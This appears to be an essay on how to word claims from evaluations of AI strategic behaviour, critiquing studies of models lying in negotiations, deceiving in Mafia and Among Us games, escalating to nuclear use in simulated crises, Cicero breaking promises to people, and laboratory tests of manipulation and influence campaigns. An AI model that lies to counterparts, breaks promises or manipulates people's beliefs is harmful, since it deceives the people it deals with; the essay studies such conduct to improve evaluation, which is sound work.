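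The published results should include the human average, the simulated average and the proxy gap for every system and proxy, with intervals that account for repeated sessions. In the lying example, the gap is 11 points. Someone who later tests a similar system with the same proxy can then see how far the proxy's results were from human results, and judge whether a new 5-point difference is worth checking with people.

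## Wording claims about a system's strategic dispositions

Most readers of an evaluation will remember one sentence of it, so the wording of that sentence matters as much as the numbers. If a system lied in 12 of 50 negotiations with a simulated buyer, the evaluator can write that. "The system is dishonest" is a much broader claim, because it implies that the system will also lie to other buyers and in untested situations.

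### A ladder of claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| **The system did this in these runs** | Transcripts, the number of runs, the model version, the prompts and the rules |
| **It does this against varied programs and models** | Repeated runs with several wordings of the prompt, against opponents of different kinds, including some that are new to whoever wrote the prompt |
| **It does this with people of a stated kind** | Sessions with such people, or with a stand-in that has matched them on the same conduct |
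| **It is disposed to do this** | The same conduct across a stated range of opponents, labels, stakes and time limits, including cases the evaluator predicted in advance |

Transcripts are enough to verify a claim about how a system played in particular runs. A claim about how it plays against varied programs and models also covers future games against unfamiliar opponents, so the tested opponents have to differ in ways that could change how the system plays. For example, if neither the system nor any of twenty scripts ever defects first, every game is cooperative throughout, and the twenty scripts amount to a single opponent.

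Anyone making a claim about people should say who they were, what they could win and what they knew about the system. "People" with no further description usually means paid volunteers who played for less than an hour.

A disposition claim doesn't have to cover play with people. "This model tends to invent rival offers when it haggles with other models over a price" can be supported without human sessions, but it requires many price negotiations, with several models and under several opponent labels. Such a claim can be checked because it states the conditions it covers. In PieArena, Grok 3 lied far more often when only the price was at stake, so "Grok 3 rarely lies" would have been wrong as a general statement even about play between models.

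### One lie tells more than no lies

Suppose a system lies in 20% of the negotiations in which the buyer asks about rival offers, and never otherwise. Simulated buyers ask in 1% of negotiations, while people ask in 40%. The system will lie in 0.2% of negotiations with simulated buyers and in 8% of those with people. An evaluator who runs 300 simulated negotiations has a 55% chance of seeing no lies. In 300 negotiations with people, the system would lie about 24 times.

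When an act such as lying never occurs in *n* independent runs, its true rate under the same conditions is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or about 1% for 300 runs. If the runs used simulated buyers, this limit does not apply to human buyers, who may create occasions for lying that the simulated buyers did not.

A single clear lie to a simulated buyer shows that the system can lie to serve its goal, and that its training does not always prevent this. The system could still lie less often to people, for example if it lies only when it takes the other side for a program. So the lie justifies writing that the system "can deceive, and sometimes does", but not that it "will deceive customers".

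The evaluator also has to rule out an honest mistake. The transcript should show that the system had the correct information, contradicted it and stood to gain. A seller that misstates its own costs in the buyer's favour has probably made an error.

This asymmetry disappears when the question is whether the lie works. If a model believes the lie, that is as much evidence about that model's judgment as about the liar's skill. For instance, the injected commands in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition may work only on models.

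### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

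The rules may explain much of this. Each turn, territory shifts towards the side that escalated further, in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead wins the game. A side that makes concessions therefore tends to lose territory. Refusing to concede may reflect an aggressive tendency, or it may be a sensible way to win this game. A version of the game that rewarded compromise would help distinguish these explanations.

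Actions matched announcements about 70% of the time, and Payne treats many of the mismatches as deception. But as Payne describes the turn order, each side sees the other's announcement only after both have committed to their actions. A false announcement therefore can't mislead the opponent about the action it accompanies, though it can affect how much the opponent trusts later announcements. The 70% is best read as a measure of consistency. The models' private reasoning is better evidence of an intention to deceive. For example, one model wrote that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit".

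A game's outcome can also differ from what the model chose. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two of its 13 games but did not choose it in either. Both wars began when one of the simulation's random accidents replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, and it did so once.

Payne gives the models characters, such as "a calculating hawk" for Claude and "the madman" for Gemini, but such labels can fail when the game's conditions change. An evaluator who had run only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 restrained, because it lost all four of those games against other models and its median peak escalation was 175 on a scale that ends at 1,000. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and its median peak rose to 900.

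The change in wins is weaker evidence than the change in escalation. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least as uneven as zero of four and six of eight would occur about 6% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different crisis scenarios, so the study can't fully separate their effects. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would test the narrower claim that GPT-5.2 escalates when time is about to run out.

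Gemini's label has a further problem, because the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and given to dramatic gestures. All three models played that leader, so the role can't explain the differences between them, but it could explain much of what Gemini wrote about using unpredictability as a tool.

Payne sees parallels with the 2025 prisoner's dilemma tournaments, but no people played in those either. Payne acknowledges the small number of games and scenarios, and the need to calibrate such simulations against known patterns of human reasoning. The study is good evidence that these three models will use nuclear weapons in a game like this one, but it provides no human rate for comparison.

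### "Better deceivers than people"

In the party game Mafia, a secret minority tries to avoid detection while the other players discuss whom to vote out. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared 35 simulated games among copies of GPT-4o with 28 recorded games among people. They asked another model, GPT-4 Turbo, to name the two mafia players from each game's transcript. Because GPT-4 Turbo found the mafia less often in the model games, they conclude that language models deceive better than people do.

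The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo correctly named at least one mafia player when shown each game up to the end of a given day.

| Transcript up to | Games among models | Games among people |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 1** | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| **Day 2** | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| **Day 3** | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| **Day 4** | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| **All transcripts** | 52% of 111 | 59% of 87 |
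| **Random guessing** | 38% | 40% |

The overall difference of about six points could easily be due to chance. Even if all 198 transcripts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 8 points in favor of the model games to 20 points in favor of the human ones, and they aren't independent, since the same game appears up to four times. The human games also had slightly fewer players, which made guessing easier. GPT-4 Turbo beat random guessing by 14.5 points on the model games and 18.3 points on the human ones, a gap of less than four points. The abstract describes the result as consistent regardless of the day, but it reverses on day 4.

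More data would not fix the comparison, because the two sets of games differ in almost everything besides the skill of the liars. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, compared with six for people's. A mafia player may also be hard to spot because the innocent players act suspiciously. If eight innocent copies of GPT-4o sound just like the two guilty ones, the guilty ones will blend in even if they aren't skilled deceivers.

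Kao and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo identified GPT-4o's mafia players somewhat less often than human ones, by a margin that may be due to chance. They never had a model try to fool a person or asked a person to judge the transcripts. To support the published claim, they would need to have GPT-4o play with people and compare how often those people vote out GPT-4o and a human in the same role. They cite an earlier study of a similar game that did mix people and models, although its players had to speak in turn.

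A second study gives nearly the opposite impression. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, another game of hidden saboteurs, with copies of Llama 3.2. The saboteurs mostly gave vague or evasive answers and seldom lied outright, and deception rarely improved their chances of winning. Milkowski and Weninger generalize these findings to "current agents", though they tested only one model family.

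The two results don't conflict if each is worded as a finding about one model in one game. Outright lies were also rare among Llama copies, but this is clearly weak evidence about play with people, because a human player might ask a saboteur a direct question that a vague answer would not satisfy.

### Fifteen thousand negotiations without a person

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and more careful comparison, run at Yale. Five models bargained over the same 600 products in every pairing and both roles, including against their own copies, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The models made binding offers through a separate command, so the researchers did not have to guess whether a price in a message was an offer.

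OpenAI's o3 did best, keeping 47.2% of the gain as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller, and closing more deals than any other model in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, kept only 24.3% of the gain and closed the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that a high opening followed by measured concessions was the most effective strategy they observed, and caution against "helpful and agreeable" defaults in competitive settings.

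The ranking of o3 is well supported for play among these five models. The explanation for it is less secure, because the models differ in many ways besides their opening offers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was competitive as a seller, so calling it a weak negotiator is accurate only with the words "as a buyer". The prompt advised every model to open aggressively and pace its concessions, so the study measured how well models carried out that advice, not how they would choose to bargain without it.

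Bergemann and colleagues state that their design "does not test against human counterparts", who may bargain in a qualitatively different way. They cite earlier agents, trained on eBay records, that outperformed human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer, which gives some reason to expect the direction of their own results to carry over to humans. However, a person who hears a price three times the seller's cost can look elsewhere.

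A training experiment in the same paper shows how the choice of measure can make a claim too strong. Fine-tuning on example negotiations roughly doubled the share of the gain that small models kept, but that share counts only completed deals. Against GPT-4.1, the larger model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Even at 68%, the highest share reported for any price range, it would have kept only about 34% of the gain available across all negotiations, down from 38% before training. It is accurate to say that the model "held out for better terms", but not that it "became a better negotiator".

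### Promises to people: Cicero

Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for Diplomacy with messages, is an older case with a great advantage, because it played with people. Researchers can compare each promise in its messages with the order that followed. If Cicero promised to support a person's attack and then ordered its unit elsewhere, it broke that promise, whatever its internal reason. There is also evidence of persuasion when a person changes plans after receiving a suggestion.

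Later researchers could therefore measure broken promises and persuasion directly, without assuming that a model reacts as a person would. Their findings apply to a specialised program that combined a language model with a planning system, and are weak evidence of how today's general models would treat an ally. The same measurements would work with any model that plays the game with people.

### How laboratories word their own results

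Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the new models' abilities and risks published in September, describes a test in which the model runs a campaign on simulated social media for several weeks. The test has two scenarios, discouraging people from voting and inflaming social divisions. To measure raw capability, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, with reduced training against harmful requests. This version scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, higher than the three earlier models compared.

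Those scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger level, which covers models that can run deceptive campaigns with little human help and exploit people's trust. Anthropic nevertheless calls the result inconclusive, a careful wording that leaves open the possibility of danger. The scores are close to the maximum, so the test no longer separates strong models, and the targets were users simulated by Claude. The company notes that only human participants can show whether a person comes to trust the model or keeps a changed belief.

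Anthropic's conclusion in the July card was more definite and reassuring. On the same kind of test, it reported that the helpful-only Claude Opus 5 "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". A low score can support that conclusion for the practical side of a campaign, such as opening accounts and getting round bans. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because simulated users might be harder to win over than people. In the scenario about social divisions, Opus 5 scored 26.0, only 2.5 points below the model whose result was inconclusive.

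Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes Vending-Bench, a simulated business test. A high profit on this test supports a claim about running a simulated business, but a claim about bargaining with people would need a test with human suppliers or customers.

Google has done more testing with human participants. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. In experiments Google DeepMind announced in March 2026, 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India interacted with a model on public policy, finance or health. The model could manipulate when prompted to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behavior. Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for how it tests models, including Gemini 3 Pro. A reader should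 still look for human results on the particular model, since a method developed with people can later be used without them.

### Where model opponents are enough

Human play is the wrong standard for a system that will deal mainly with other systems. If a purchasing agent will haggle with sellers' agents, its target population is models. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail negotiations between agents, and describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for a phone when its user had hoped to spend $500. Those findings can be taken seriously without human opponents. According to MIT Sloan, Vaccaro and colleagues' competition included more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, far more than would be feasible in any human study.

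The test opponents must still resemble those the system will meet, in roughly the same proportions. If a person can step in to approve the deal, human conduct matters again.

Ethics is another strong reason to use proxies. No one should try to keep real people from voting to test whether a model is good at it. Experiments with consenting adults and harmless topics can provide some of the evidence, but the most dangerous conduct may never be tested directly on humans. Evaluators then have to act on indirect evidence and describe it as such.

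Early warning doesn't require exact figures either. Suppose 10 of 100 systems would deceive people in a harmful way, and a test with simulated people flags nine of them along with 27 harmless ones. Only a quarter of the flagged systems are dangerous, so saying "this system deceives people" about a flagged system would usually be false. The test is still very useful, because a laboratory can concentrate on 36 systems and overlook only one dangerous one. But nobody can know how many dangerous systems a test misses without results from real people for at least some of them. Until a laboratory has those results, it has good reason to be cautious about the systems that were flagged but little reason to relax about those that passed.

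### A reporting template

An evaluator can fill in a few sentences before writing anything more general:

> In [number] runs of [game], [system and version] did [act] [number] times. Its opponents were [kinds of opponent], which the system's prompt described as [label]. The rules rewarded [conduct], and the prompt suggested [tactics]. [No people took part / People of a stated kind took part, with result]. The claim covers [opponents and situations].

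The coverage of Payne's study shows why each blank matters. The headline of Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) turns the result into a taste. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* errs in the other direction, with models "threatening" nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, when 95% is the share of games in which a side used the weapons. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 446*, a newsletter, writes that models use nuclear weapons "more often and earlier than humans in the same scenario", although no human played it. With the blanks filled in, Clark's sentence would become:

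GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other and copies of themselves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the crises. The rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, and some escalations were simulated accidents. No people played, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have used the weapons less often or later.
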